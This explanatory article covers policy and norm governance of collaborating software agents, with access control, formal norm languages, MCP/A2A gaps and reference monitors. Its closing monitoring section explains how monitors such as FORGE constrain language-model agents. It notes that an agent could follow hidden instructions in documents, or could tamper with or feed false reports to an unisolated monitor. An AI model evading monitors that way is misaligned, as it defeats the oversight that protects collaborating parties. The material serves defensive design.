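# Policy-governed secure collaboration among autonomous agents

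## What does it mean to govern collaboration between agents by policy?

Policy-governed secure collaboration is a problem in computer security. People and organizations that have no authority over one another want to share data, equipment and work, and they need explicit rules to keep the sharing from doing harm. Hospitals face this problem when they exchange patient records, as do companies that build a product together. Increasingly, software agents make requests, grant them and pass along the results without a person watching each step.

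Singh's *Policy-Governed Secure Collaboration* uses ocean laboratories that share an instrument to illustrate the problem. Suppose two laboratories, Northshore and Eastbay, survey the same stretch of coast. Northshore owns an underwater glider, an unmanned vehicle that measures temperature and salinity. Eastbay owns twenty years of records of the local currents. Eastbay's agent plans measurements and requests glider time from Northshore's agent, which keeps the glider's calendar and answers the requests. Neither director can give orders to the other's staff. The arrangement also keeps changing. In Singh's version, new laboratories join, an oil spill pushes low-priority users off the instrument, and the members forbid one another to publish shared results alone. When a researcher breaks that ban to warn the public of a danger, the group has to be able to excuse the breach.

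A *principal* is a person or organization, such as Northshore or Eastbay, that an agent acts for and that others can hold to account. An *agent* is software that decides and acts for a principal. Both agents here run on large language models, which are programs trained on text that can read a request in ordinary English and choose what to do next. An *authority domain* is the set of resources and agents that one principal has the right to make decisions about. The glider is in Northshore's domain, and the current records are in Eastbay's. A copy of those records on Northshore's disks is harder to place, because Northshore controls the disks but Eastbay still has a stake in the contents.

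Policies and norms both govern this collaboration. A *policy* is a rule that one party adopts to decide what its own agents and resources will do. For example, Northshore lends the glider to outsiders for at most twelve hours a week. A *norm* is a rule between two named parties that sets what one may expect of the other. Under one such norm, Northshore may expect Eastbay not to publish joint results without Northshore's agreement.

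### The 2012 problem statement

Nicol, Sanders and colleagues (2012) gave the problem its standard formulation in *Science of Security Hard Problems*, which lists policy-governed secure collaboration as the second of five hard problems. They worked at three university research centres, or "Lablets", that the US National Security Agency had set up at Illinois, North Carolina State and Carnegie Mellon to put security research on a scientific footing. The challenge is to find ways to express and enforce rules for data when its users have different needs and belong to different authority domains. Collaborators answer to different laws and take different views of risk, so they may harm each other even when everyone means well.

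Nicol and colleagues divide the work into five parts, which look like this for the two laboratories:

1. Languages. The laboratories need a way to write down what counts as correct conduct between them and what each will do with its own databases and equipment, including how authority over a shared resource passes from one party to another.
2. Analysis. Someone has to check that the policies, once combined, respect the norms. Could the right to steer the glider ever reach a party that should not have it? Could a party that needs that right lose it?
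3. Enactment. Software must decide each request quickly as it arrives, which takes data structures built for fast lookup.
4. Enforcement. The parties must not harm each other despite their independence. One tool for this is a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that checks each action before it takes effect and can block it.
5. Trust. Each party's confidence in the others shifts with experience and feeds back into its policies. If Eastbay twice overruns its slot, Northshore may cut the twelve hours to six.

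Nicol and colleagues tie trust to a particular norm. For example, Alice may find Bob reliable at keeping her information private but unreliable at keeping his promise to patch his computer, and a single trust score would hide the difference.

### Norms hold between parties, policies are local

The paper's central distinction is that "norms are interactive; policies are local". The parties accept norms in negotiation, or a wider society sets them, but each party adopts its policies alone. For example, Northshore and Eastbay agree on the norm that neither will publish joint results unilaterally. Eastbay then decides for itself how to comply, whether through a human reviewer, a block in its upload software, or a line in its agent's instructions.

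Nicol and colleagues therefore propose to check each party's policies against the norms rather than against the other parties' policies. Eastbay can then keep its internal rules private and change them whenever it likes, provided that they still comply. Northshore cannot check compliance by reading those rules, so it needs some other way to see whether Eastbay is keeping to the norms. The paper calls this visibility "vividness".

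Norms in this sense are also narrower than social norms such as "private information should not be published", which apply vaguely to everyone. In the paper's example, Alice prohibits Bob from passing on the private information she gives him. Because the rule is directed at Bob, it makes him answerable for what he does and protects him from having to answer for what others do. Likewise, if a third laboratory leaks the survey results, Eastbay has not broken its promise to Northshore. Prohibitions are one of five types of norm, alongside commitments, authorizations, powers and sanctions.

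A party can also adopt a policy that deliberately breaks a norm. Nicol and colleagues mention a party that would rather pay a fine than keep a commitment. Eastbay might decide that publishing first is worth the penalty, and its policies would then be consistent with each other but in breach of the agreement. The distinction between norms and policies lets an analyst describe this without calling it a malfunction. A later summary of the centres' work, SoS-VO's *Lablet Research on Policy-Governed Secure Collaboration*, describes norms as standards of correct collaborative behaviour and policies as ways of achieving different collaborative behaviours. The word "different" implies that the behaviour a policy achieves need not be correct.

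### Access control

Most computer systems that govern sharing do so through access control, which determines whether a requester may perform a given action on a resource under given conditions. Each rule specifies a requester, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is either *permit* or *deny*. The software compares each request with the rules and returns one of these two effects. The designer must also decide what happens when no rule matches (usually the request is denied) and when one rule permits a request but another denies it (often the denial takes precedence).

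The classic access control models differ mainly in who writes the rules. Under discretionary access control, the owner of each resource decides who can use it, so a Northshore engineer who owns a calibration file can share it with a colleague at Eastbay. Under mandatory access control, a central authority attaches labels to users and resources, and nobody can override them, not even the author of a file. In military classification, the standard example, an officer cleared for "secret" cannot read a "top secret" report. The Bell–LaPadula model adds that the officer cannot write secret material into an unclassified file, since that would leak information to a lower level. The Biba model reverses these restrictions to protect accuracy, keeping unreliable data out of records that others rely on.

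Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead of people. Northshore defines a role of glider pilot, gives the role the right to set a course, and assigns each new pilot to it. An organization with thousands of employees can manage its permissions this way without writing a rule for each employee. Researchers have since extended all of these models with limits based on time and context, with delegation, and with duties that come with using a resource.

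A rule for the glider could look like this:

```
Northshore's policy for the glider

PERMIT  reserve the glider
  WHO   an agent acting for survey staff at Eastbay
  IF    hours booked this week + hours requested <= 12
  AND   no oil spill response is under way

DENY    every other request from outside Northshore
```

Suppose Eastbay has already booked eight hours this week and its agent asks for three more. The total would be eleven and no spill is under way, so the software permits the reservation. If the agent asked for five hours instead, the total would be thirteen. The first rule would no longer match, so the last line would apply and the software would deny the request. During a spill, the software denies every Eastbay request for the same reason, however small.

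Rules this simple are easy to check by eye, but checking is harder when users can also grant rights to each other. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled such a system as a table of who holds which right over what, together with commands that change the table. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right could eventually leak to someone who should not hold it. Nicol and colleagues recount that later researchers found restricted versions of the model in which an algorithm can decide this, in some cases quickly. Guarantees about how privileges spread therefore require limits on what the rules can express, even inside a single organization.

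### Where single-owner models fall short

Northshore's rule is a sensible policy, and it works as long as everything it depends on is inside Northshore. But its first condition depends on who belongs to Eastbay's survey staff, which only Eastbay knows. If Eastbay dismisses an oceanographer on Monday and tells nobody, Northshore's software will still grant her agent glider time on Tuesday.

The publication ban is a worse fit for access control. Once the measurements are on Eastbay's servers, Northshore cannot stop Eastbay from publishing them, because publication would happen entirely within Eastbay's domain. Permission to use the glider also does not, by itself, oblige Eastbay to hand over the raw readings afterwards or Northshore to keep the glider in working order. Some access control models do attach obligations to use, but somebody still needs standing to demand that those obligations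 be met, and between two independent laboratories that standing has to come from an agreement.

None of the classic models supplies the missing authority. Mandatory control requires a body above both laboratories to assign the labels, and role-based control requires someone to define roles for both staffs. Discretionary control lets each owner decide who gets access, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between owners over a dataset they made together. Nicol and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption that one organization, such as a hospital, owns or controls all the resources in question. Managing access may be complicated even in that case, but it is much harder when several independent parties have only partly aligned interests and none can overrule the rest.

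The two laboratories could avoid the problem by giving the glider and the data to a joint facility with a single owner. That may well be the best choice for a long partnership. But for a six-month survey, both laboratories would have to give up control of their most valuable assets, and the facility would face the same problem with its next outside partner.

Singh calls managerial control over resources "necessary but not sufficient". When rules from above ignore what users need, users work around them and create security holes. An ethnographic study of health care by Blythe, Koppel and colleagues, listed by SoS-VO, supports this. It found that well-intentioned staff routinely circumvented security measures to treat patients. The usual alternative to managerial control is to settle things by hand, through phone calls and email. Singh objects that this is slow, can't keep up with fine-grained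 decisions in real time, and doesn't show the reasons for a decision. These objections are stronger when the requests come from an agent, which may send dozens in an hour.

Singh proposes treating the collaboration as an organization in its own right. The joint survey would have an identity, roles and norms, and it would outlast any particular member. Its main hold over members would be the threat of expulsion, so it would not command them. That threat is strong against a laboratory that needs the glider again next season but weak against one that already has the data it came for.

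### How agents now reach tools and one another

Researchers have long wanted agents that can deal with strangers on their owners' behalf. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, trace three decades of this work. Early standards for agent messages never spread across the open web. The Semantic Web, a plan to publish data in a form that machines could interpret, ran into the difficulty of annotating everything and getting everyone to agree on a vocabulary. In their view, the main bottleneck was that individual agents could not reason well enough to be useful. Language models eased this bottleneck because they can work from descriptions in ordinary words. Two open protocols now connect such agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April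 2025.

MCP carries an agent's requests to servers that offer tools to call, data to read and ready-made prompts, and returns the results. A2A carries messages, tasks and finished results between agents, along with an "agent card" that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. The A2A project's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), calls MCP the vertical layer, between an agent and its tools and databases, and A2A the horizontal layer, between peer agents.

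*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an exchange runs, and the glider request follows it closely. Eastbay's agent fetches the card from a standard address on Northshore's website. The card lists the skills Northshore's agent offers and explains how a client must authenticate. Eastbay's agent proves its identity and sends a message asking for three hours on Tuesday. Northshore's agent opens a task, which has its own identifier. If the request doesn't state a purpose, Northshore's agent sets the task to "input required", and the task waits until Eastbay's agent supplies one. Northshore's agent can then use MCP to call the laboratory's scheduling tool, after which it marks the task completed and returns the booking.

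Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. Eastbay, as the client, receives a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see the tools, memory or plan of Northshore's agent. This suits the separation of norms from policies, because Northshore can change its twelve-hour limit without telling anyone, but it also means that Eastbay cannot check how Northshore reached a refusal. The card's main fields cover identity, skills, addresses and authentication, so the laboratories must write and apply the twelve-hour limit, the spill clause and the publication ban themselves.

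Both protocols are still changing. The current MCP specification is dated July 28, 2026, and the roadmap schedules the next one for March 30, 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the July release notes, the header of each request made over the web now includes the tool's name (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a gateway can permit or deny a call to the glider scheduler without opening the body of the message. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. By November, Rijo reports, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

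Engineers who have used the protocols also report gaps. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the data company Eon reports that A2A does not carry the identity of the person behind a request, or enough provenance (the record of what an answer rests on) for a second person to check the answer. According to the MCP roadmap, that protocol has a related weakness. Its authorization process assumes that a person at a browser can give consent, but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or an agent that starts further agents, which ought to receive narrower authority than their parent. Northshore's rule first requires that the request come from an agent acting for survey staff, and Northshore cannot establish this from a plain A2A message.

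## How can the terms of a collaboration be written as formal norms?

A program can check the norms between the two laboratories only if they are written in a fixed form. In 2012, Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* set out such a form for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million US project in which thousands of scientists, teachers and enthusiasts were to share gliders, buoys and datasets. Most of these resources would belong to the members rather than the project. Singh expected nearly all of the project's software to be obsolete before it ended, so the rules could not depend on how any particular program worked.

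### The parts of a norm

Every norm in Singh's model has a *subject*, the party whose conduct is at issue, and an *object*, the other party to the relation. The *context* is the organization within which they deal with each other, here the joint survey. The *antecedent* is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the *consequent* is the act or outcome that the norm is about. Eastbay's promise to give back the glider then looks like this:

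```
C(Eastbay, Northshore, joint survey,
  Northshore asks for the glider,
  Eastbay returns it within one hour)
```

The C stands for commitment. The table shows one norm of each of the five types, all with the joint survey as context.

| Type | Subject | Object | Antecedent | Consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (promise) | Eastbay | Northshore | Northshore asks for the glider | Eastbay returns it within one hour |
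| Authorization (permission) | Eastbay | Northshore | It is between 7 and 9 p.m. on Tuesday | Eastbay steers the glider |
| Prohibition (ban) | Eastbay | Northshore | Northshore has not agreed | Eastbay publishes joint results outside the survey |
| Sanction (penalty) | Eastbay | Joint survey | Eastbay has broken the publication ban | The survey expels Eastbay |
| Power (ability to change norms) | Northshore | Joint survey | Northshore owns an instrument | Northshore adds it to the shared pool by declaring so |

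Each norm is owed by one party to another, so banning both laboratories from publishing requires two norms. Northshore can then lift Eastbay's ban for one article while remaining bound by its own.

The context gives an injured party somewhere to complain. In Singh's example, a scientist at a Monterey laboratory misuses an instrument owned by a scientist at a Chesapeake laboratory. The owner complains to the Chesapeake laboratory, which passes the complaint through the organization the two laboratories have formed. Monterey must then discipline its scientist or risk expulsion from that organization. An organization is itself a principal in this model, so it can join other organizations and have obligations to its members, such as keeping their personal data safe.

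A laboratory that joins the survey in its fourth month adopts a role that comes with a set of norms, so it should not have to negotiate each one afresh. Singh sorts these norms into qualifications (what a party needs to take the role), privileges (what it gains) and liabilities (what it takes on). Singh, Arrott and colleagues illustrate this in *The Uses of Norms* with a PhD committee. A professor needs a university identity to join, may then read the student's lab notebook and decide whether the student passes, and must attend the defence.

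The survey might have a *user* role, whose holders can request instruments but may not share them with outsiders, and an *owner* role, which adds the power to contribute instruments. Each privilege is a liability for somebody else. For example, Eastbay's permission to steer on Tuesday evening means that Northshore has to allow it.

Norms leave each party free to choose its own policies. Singh turns a commitment into a rule for the subject's agent, of the form "if the antecedent holds and my policy agrees, attempt the consequent". When Northshore asks for the glider, Eastbay's policy determines any details the commitment doesn't specify, such as where the glider should surface. If Eastbay's agent has no policy for a commitment, either the agent is unfinished or the role requires too much.

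### When does a norm count as satisfied or violated?

A norm becomes active when a party creates it. It stays conditional until its antecedent holds and is then in force. A party can also suspend a norm. For example, Eastbay's promise goes on hold if Eastbay hands the job to a charter-boat company, and it revives if the company fails to do the job. A norm terminates when its subject, its object or the organization ends it, or when time runs out. At that point, the truth of the antecedent and the consequent determines the result:

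| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Authorization | Prohibition | Sanction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| False | True | Satisfied | Violated | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| True | False | Violated | Neither | Satisfied | Neither | Violated |
| True | True | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |

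If Northshore asks for the glider at noon, Eastbay satisfies the commitment by returning it by one o'clock and violates it otherwise. Returning the glider without a request also satisfies the commitment. But if the survey ends, nobody has asked for the glider, and Eastbay still has it, the commitment is neither satisfied nor violated. To cover that case, Northshore needs a second commitment with the end of the survey as its antecedent. Gaps like this are easy to miss in an ordinary written agreement, but working through the four rows reveals them.

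Eastbay violates the authorization by steering at ten o'clock, but not by staying away at eight, since a permission doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Permissions can overlap. If Northshore has separately allowed Eastbay to steer at any hour with the duty officer's approval, then steering at ten with that approval violates the narrow permission but satisfies the broad one. Singh disregards the apparent violation in such cases.

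Eastbay violates the publication ban if it publishes while Northshore has not agreed. If Northshore agrees, the antecedent is false and the ban does not apply. A power counts as violated when its holder tries to use it and the attempt fails. For example, Northshore's power is violated if it declares its glider part of the pool and the survey's directory does not list it.

Two entries in the table look doubtful. If Northshore's software locks Eastbay out at eight on Tuesday, the authorization ends as "neither", even though Northshore has broken its word. If the survey never expels Eastbay for breaking the ban, the sanction also ends as "neither", so nobody has failed a duty. Singh changes both entries in later course slides, *Norms and Organizations* (2025). The party that grants an authorization is now accountable for it, so a lockout would be Northshore's failure. A sanction is now written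 as a commitment to impose the penalty, rather than as a separate type, so somebody can be blamed for not keeping it.

The slides also use a newer notation, Cupid, that handles deadlines. In one example, a seller quotes a price for a pear on June 1 and commits to ship within four days once the buyer has accepted and paid. The buyer does both on June 2, but the seller does not ship, and a database query lists the commitment as violated on June 7.

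### Power without permission

Access control uses the word *permit* both for whether an act will work and for whether the actor is entitled to do it. Singh separates the two with the example of a system administrator who can admit new people to the ocean project by creating accounts for them, but may not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account without approval, the new member can still log in, because she had the power to make him a member. But she has broken a prohibition, so the project may later revoke the account and penalize her.

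If the model included only permission, it would have to treat the new member as never having joined or the administrator as having done nothing wrong. Neither would fit the facts, especially if the new member has been booking instruments for a week. Singh takes the underlying idea from earlier work by Jones and Sergot, in which a physical act "counts as" an institutional one. Typing a name into a form counts as admitting a member, just as signing a paper can count as selling a house. Singh simplifies this for software by making the physical act a message, so whoever holds a power can exercise it just by sending one.

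A party can be better off without a power. In another of Singh's examples, Yong can publish a report just by emailing it to a website and Zhang cannot, which protects Zhang from publishing something by mistake. Eastbay's agent could publish data by mistake if it holds the password to a public data portal, so Eastbay might do better to take the password away than to remind the agent of the publication ban.

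### Changing a norm

Norms change as the parties deal with each other. Singh describes six operations, which for the glider commitment are these:

- Create. Eastbay promises to return the glider on request.
- Discharge. Eastbay returns it.
- Cancel. Eastbay backs out, which may count as a violation.
- Release. Northshore lets Eastbay off.
- Delegate. Eastbay passes the duty to a charter-boat company.
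- Assign. Northshore passes its claim to the university that has booked the glider next.

Only the party with the claim can release or assign it, and only the party that owes the duty can perform the other four operations. Northshore therefore cannot create a debt for Eastbay by announcing one. In the slides, Singh labels a promise declared by its beneficiary "Delusional!" and has the other agent ignore it. Consent resembles a release because the protected party lifts a norm that exists for its benefit.

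Delegating a norm passes on a burden, whereas a delegation chain in computer security passes on authority. A party can receive one without the other. If the charter company takes over the duty to bring back the glider but receives no right to steer it, the company may be unable to do what it has promised. Delegation also doesn't always free the original party, Eastbay, from its duty, so Northshore may still be able to hold Eastbay to account.

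When messages cross in transit, two parties can disagree about whether a commitment holds. Suppose Eastbay sends a cancellation just as Northshore sends its request for the glider. Northshore believes its request has brought the promise into force, while Eastbay believes the promise no longer exists. Singh calls two parties *aligned* when any commitment that the creditor infers from its own record of messages also follows from the debtor's. To keep them aligned, creditors must tell debtors when a condition has come true, debtors must tell creditors when they have performed, and a cancellation that arrives after the promise has come into force must have no effect.

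One norm can also depend on the state of another. In the pear example, a second commitment obliges the seller to refund the full payment within nine days after the first is violated. The second commitment can also bind a different party. For example, the joint survey might promise Northshore that it will pay for a recovery boat if Eastbay fails to return the glider. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a power that depends on a violation in the same way. In its scenario, hospitals look for donor organs through a supervising body, and no hospital may accept an organ after being offered a better match. If a hospital does so, the body gains the power to withdraw the hospital's certificate. Singh's 2012 model excludes norms that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle.

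### Roots in law and logic

The idea of norms directed from one party to another comes from law. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations, and sorted these into pairs. Northshore's *claim* to the glider's return is the same relation as Eastbay's *duty* to return it, seen from the other side. A *privilege* is freedom from another's claim. A *power* is the ability to change another's claims and duties, and an *immunity* is freedom from such a power. Singh's commitments, authorizations and powers follow this scheme closely. Singh has no separate type for immunity, but the rule that only Eastbay can create Eastbay's commitments has much the same effect.

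The other root is deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Charpenay and colleagues note that much of the research on norms for agents draws on it. In its simplest form, it can state that the glider must be back by one o'clock. That statement doesn't specify who must bring it back, and a version that names the person still doesn't specify who may complain. The second omission is more serious for two laboratories with no common superior, because only a party with standing can demand performance or waive it.

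### Other ways to write the rules

Around 2000, researchers built several policy languages for governing software agents. *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning*, by Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, compares three of them: KAoS, Rei and Ponder. All three let an administrator change a system's behavior without changing its source code.

Ponder can express permissions, duties to act, duties to refrain, limits on the information a requester receives, and delegations of rights. KAoS rules can permit or forbid an action, and require it or waive the requirement. They refer to an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes, so a rule about "survey instruments" covers a new glider as soon as somebody classifies it as one. Rei also uses an ontology, and adds messages that agents use to delegate and revoke rights, which brings it closest to Singh's powers.

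An ontology makes rules easier to extend while the system is running, but harder to enforce. De Coi and Olmedilla (2008), in *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages*, considered the comparison by Tonti and colleagues to be "rather an argument for ontology-based systems". According to the paper that introduced the later language *OWL-POLAR*, agent policy languages tend to be limited either in what they can express or by how hard they are to reason with.

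Northshore could write its twelve-hour limit in any of the three languages. But they are meant for administrators, so they are little better suited to the publication ban than access control is.

An *electronic institution* is a shared platform that agents must enter to deal with one another. Its designers specify the roles, the structure of each conversation and the norms. One example is Carrel, the Spanish organ-allocation design on which Charpenay and colleagues based their scenario. It used a framework called ISLANDER, in which "governor" agents prevent participants from breaking the rules. Such an institution can express most of what the two laboratories need. It has strong control over what agents do on the platform, but not over a press release that Eastbay issues from its own website.

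Interaction protocols define which messages the parties can exchange. The older agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, defined a message by the beliefs and intentions behind it. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the standard criticism that nobody can inspect the beliefs of another party's agent. Many researchers therefore defined messages by what both sides can observe, such as the commitments a message creates.

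BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, goes further and derives the order of messages from the information in them. A booking protocol for the glider could be three lines long:

```
Eastbay    -> Northshore: Request [out ID key, out hours]
Northshore -> Eastbay:    Grant   [in ID key, in hours, out decision]
Northshore -> Eastbay:    Refuse  [in ID key, in hours, out decision]
```

The sender must already know every item marked *in* and supplies every item marked *out*. Northshore therefore cannot grant a request before it has received one. It also cannot both grant and refuse the same request, because each reply supplies the decision and nobody can supply the same item twice. (A third mark, *nil*, is for items that the sender must not know yet.)

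In *Langshaw*, Singh, Christie and Chopra replaced messages with actions, which are closer to how people describe their dealings. Their language has a *sayso* clause that ranks who may decide each detail. In their purchase example, the buyer ranks first on the item and the seller on the price. A *nono* clause lists pairs of actions that cannot both happen, and a *nogo* clause lists actions that block a later one.

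A program then checks whether the protocol is safe (no forbidden pair can occur) and live (it always reaches an end). If the designer forgets to state that accepting and rejecting exclude each other, the program finds that the buyer could reject the goods while the shipper delivers them. Singh and colleagues ran the liveness check on thirteen small protocols, and each run took less than a second on a laptop.

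A protocol of this kind can fix who decides what and in which order, but it cannot express any obligation Eastbay has to Northshore after the conversation ends. Singh's slides therefore combine protocols with norms, and agents work out the state of each norm from the messages the protocol delivers. Northshore's software thus cannot detect a violation if it never receives a message showing what Eastbay has published.

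### What MCP and A2A leave out

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, for six elements of group governance (*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*). A protocol could score two points per element for full support and one for partial support. MCP and A2A each scored one point out of twelve.

| Element | MCP | A2A |
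|---|---|---|
| Membership (admission, removal, roles) | Absent | Partial |
| Structured deliberation | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping a record of dissent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a human | Absent | Absent |
| Tamper-evident audit | Partial | Absent |

Membership is the only feature Kang and Diponegoro tested for that corresponds directly to a part of Singh's model. MCP has no concept of joining a group. A2A's agent cards count towards partial support for membership, but A2A has no message for admitting an agent to the joint survey, giving it the role of owner, or expelling it. Kang and Diponegoro did not test for commitments, prohibitions or powers, because they treat enforcing norms as part of deliberation and voting. They also examined an MCP schema from November 2025, which the July 2026 specification has replaced.

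Petrova and colleagues found that neither protocol natively addresses accountability. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), A2A can carry a negotiation but does not define one, so the exchange in which two laboratories agree on a norm has no standard form. The states of an A2A task are the closest thing to a norm's life cycle, but they track the progress of work, so a task's "failed" status does not show whether anyone broke a promise.

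Kang and Diponegoro counted only what the specifications define, but both protocols can carry a norm as ordinary content. A2A also has an extension mechanism that could be used to define norms, although nobody had proposed a governance extension by June. Until somebody does, two laboratories can exchange the text of a commitment over A2A, but a third that joins later will need custom software to interpret it.

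### The cost of writing norms

The usual objection to formal norms is that they take too much work. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of eighteen agent protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write that earlier formal languages had rich meanings but depended on handcrafted ontologies that were hard to maintain, and that they often proved too brittle for open settings. Agents built on language models can now work from plain English, which makes a formal notation look even less attractive.

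One reply is that the rules exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Yuan and colleagues themselves note that when a protocol leaves meaning unspecified, developers put it in prompts and wrapper code, where it creates hidden maintenance work. In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) found such an unstated rule in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for shopping by agents. The standard assumes that a shopper's agent waits for each reply before sending its next message. If the agent changes an order and immediately confirms it, and the change arrives late, the shop may process the old order.

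Christie and colleagues also rewrote the shopper's side of the checkout in Langshaw. Their agent took 97 lines of code, against 915 for Google's client, and it completed purchases with Google's sample shop. The bridge to that shop took another 163 lines. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the formal approach, because the agent relies on a library for much of its functionality and the people who counted the lines also designed Langshaw. Still, a programmer writes the library once and can reuse it for every later protocol.

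Formal norms may save even more work. The pear seller's commitment takes five lines in Cupid, from which software generates 1,060 lines of database queries to track the commitment's states. The query that finds violations accounts for 413 of those lines, and Singh calls such code nearly impossible to write by hand. In *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh collect recurring requirements so that designers don't have to start from scratch each time.

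Line counts do not measure the time people spend agreeing on the terms. Somebody at each laboratory has to decide whether a conference poster counts as publication, and whether a chart drawn from both datasets is a joint result. Singh tested the 2012 model by working through scenarios from the ocean project. This shows that the model can express those scenarios, but not how many hours such decisions take. With an informal agreement, the laboratories still have to settle these questions later, sometimes after the poster is already on display.

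Writing a norm formally is easiest to justify when it will apply to hundreds of requests or when breaching it would be expensive. By that standard, Northshore and Eastbay should write formal norms for the glider's return and the publication ban, and settle the order of names on the paper by email.

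## What can a monitor enforce while agents work?

A reference monitor checks an agent's actions from outside the agent, so enforcement doesn't depend on the language model following its instructions. If Eastbay relied on writing the publication ban into its agent's instructions, the model might misread the ban, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a document. The monitor blocks any attempt by the agent to upload joint results without Northshore's agreement, whatever the cause.

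This works only if the agent has no way around the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this requirement *complete mediation*, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. If the monitor checks Eastbay's upload tool but not its email, the results can still leave by email. The monitor must also be isolated from the agent, which could otherwise change the rules or send the monitor false reports.

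### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can achieve if its only response is to stop the program. Such a monitor sees the steps of a single run as they happen. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what the program would have done with different inputs. Three limits follow:

1. The monitor must judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
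2. If a run is unacceptable at some step, no later step can make up for it. The run might end right there, so the monitor has to stop it.
3. An unacceptable run must become recognizable as such after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to act.

Policies within these limits are *safety properties*, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P has a step i such that

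```
σ[..i] followed by τ violates P, for every continuation τ
```

where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not even all of those.

Access control is a safety property, because a single forbidden operation violates it. Rules about order can be safety properties too. Suppose Eastbay's agent may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first state and moves to the second when the agent reads a file. From then on, it stops the agent if it tries to send a message.

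Secrecy is harder to enforce. A message reveals something about a file if the message would have been different had the file been different, and the monitor can't observe that other run. It can only enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as the ban on all messages after reading. A stricter rule also blocks harmless messages, and in the extreme case it keeps everything secret by blocking every action the agent takes.

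### Why a monitor can't make an agent keep a promise

Of the five types of norm, a monitor is best at enforcing prohibitions and worst at enforcing commitments. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else until it delivers, but the provider can do nothing at all. Since it could always deliver later, the promise is never definitely broken. Even if the monitor stepped in, it could only stop the provider, and the customer would still not have the service.

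With a deadline, the monitor can detect a breach but still can't prevent it. Eastbay's promise to return the glider within an hour is a safety property, because it is broken at a definite moment, when the hour ends and the glider is not back. But the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the rule counted program steps instead, the monitor could prevent a violation by halting the program just before the limit. Such a rule would be useless for the glider, because Eastbay's agent could comply by halting while the glider was still at sea.

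Basin and colleagues (2012) refined this theory by separating the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A monitor at Northshore can likewise only observe what Eastbay publishes on its own website. If Eastbay breaks the ban there, the monitor can record the violation, and people can then respond.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

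*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress an action, perform it later, or insert an action of its own. The paper requires such a monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the policy) and transparent (it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeyed the policy).

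Suppose the two laboratories agree to swap datasets, and neither should give up its data without receiving the other's. A monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce this, because after the first transfer only the second can complete the swap. An edit automaton can hold the first dataset, report to the sender that it has gone, and release both once the second arrives. It doesn't force the second laboratory to send its data, but if that data never arrives, no data has left either laboratory. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

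Ligatti and colleagues showed that edit automata can enforce any *renewal property* that a program can check and that allows doing nothing. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Renewal properties include every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties, such as the swap.

This approach fails for the rule that every instrument a member borrows must eventually come back. If the survey has several instruments, one of them may always be out on loan, so there may never be a moment when everything is back and the monitor can release the actions it has held. If the survey has only one glider, the rule is a renewal property, but the monitor would have to hold back the loan until the glider had returned from it, which is impossible.

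Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because the recipient never got the email. It also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. A monitor with the right key could order the glider home when the hour ran out, but it couldn't send a boat if the glider's battery had died.

### How FORGE reaches a verdict

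In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a monitor they built for language-model agents. They observe that the safety of many actions depends on context. An email based on a public document is harmless, but the same email may be a leak if the agent has also read a confidential file and a document from a stranger. FORGE therefore bases its verdicts on provenance, the record of what may have influenced an action.

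FORGE wraps the functions through which an agent calls its model, uses tools and makes web requests. The wrappers record this activity and hold each security-relevant action until the monitor returns a verdict. They do not change the agent's reasoning.

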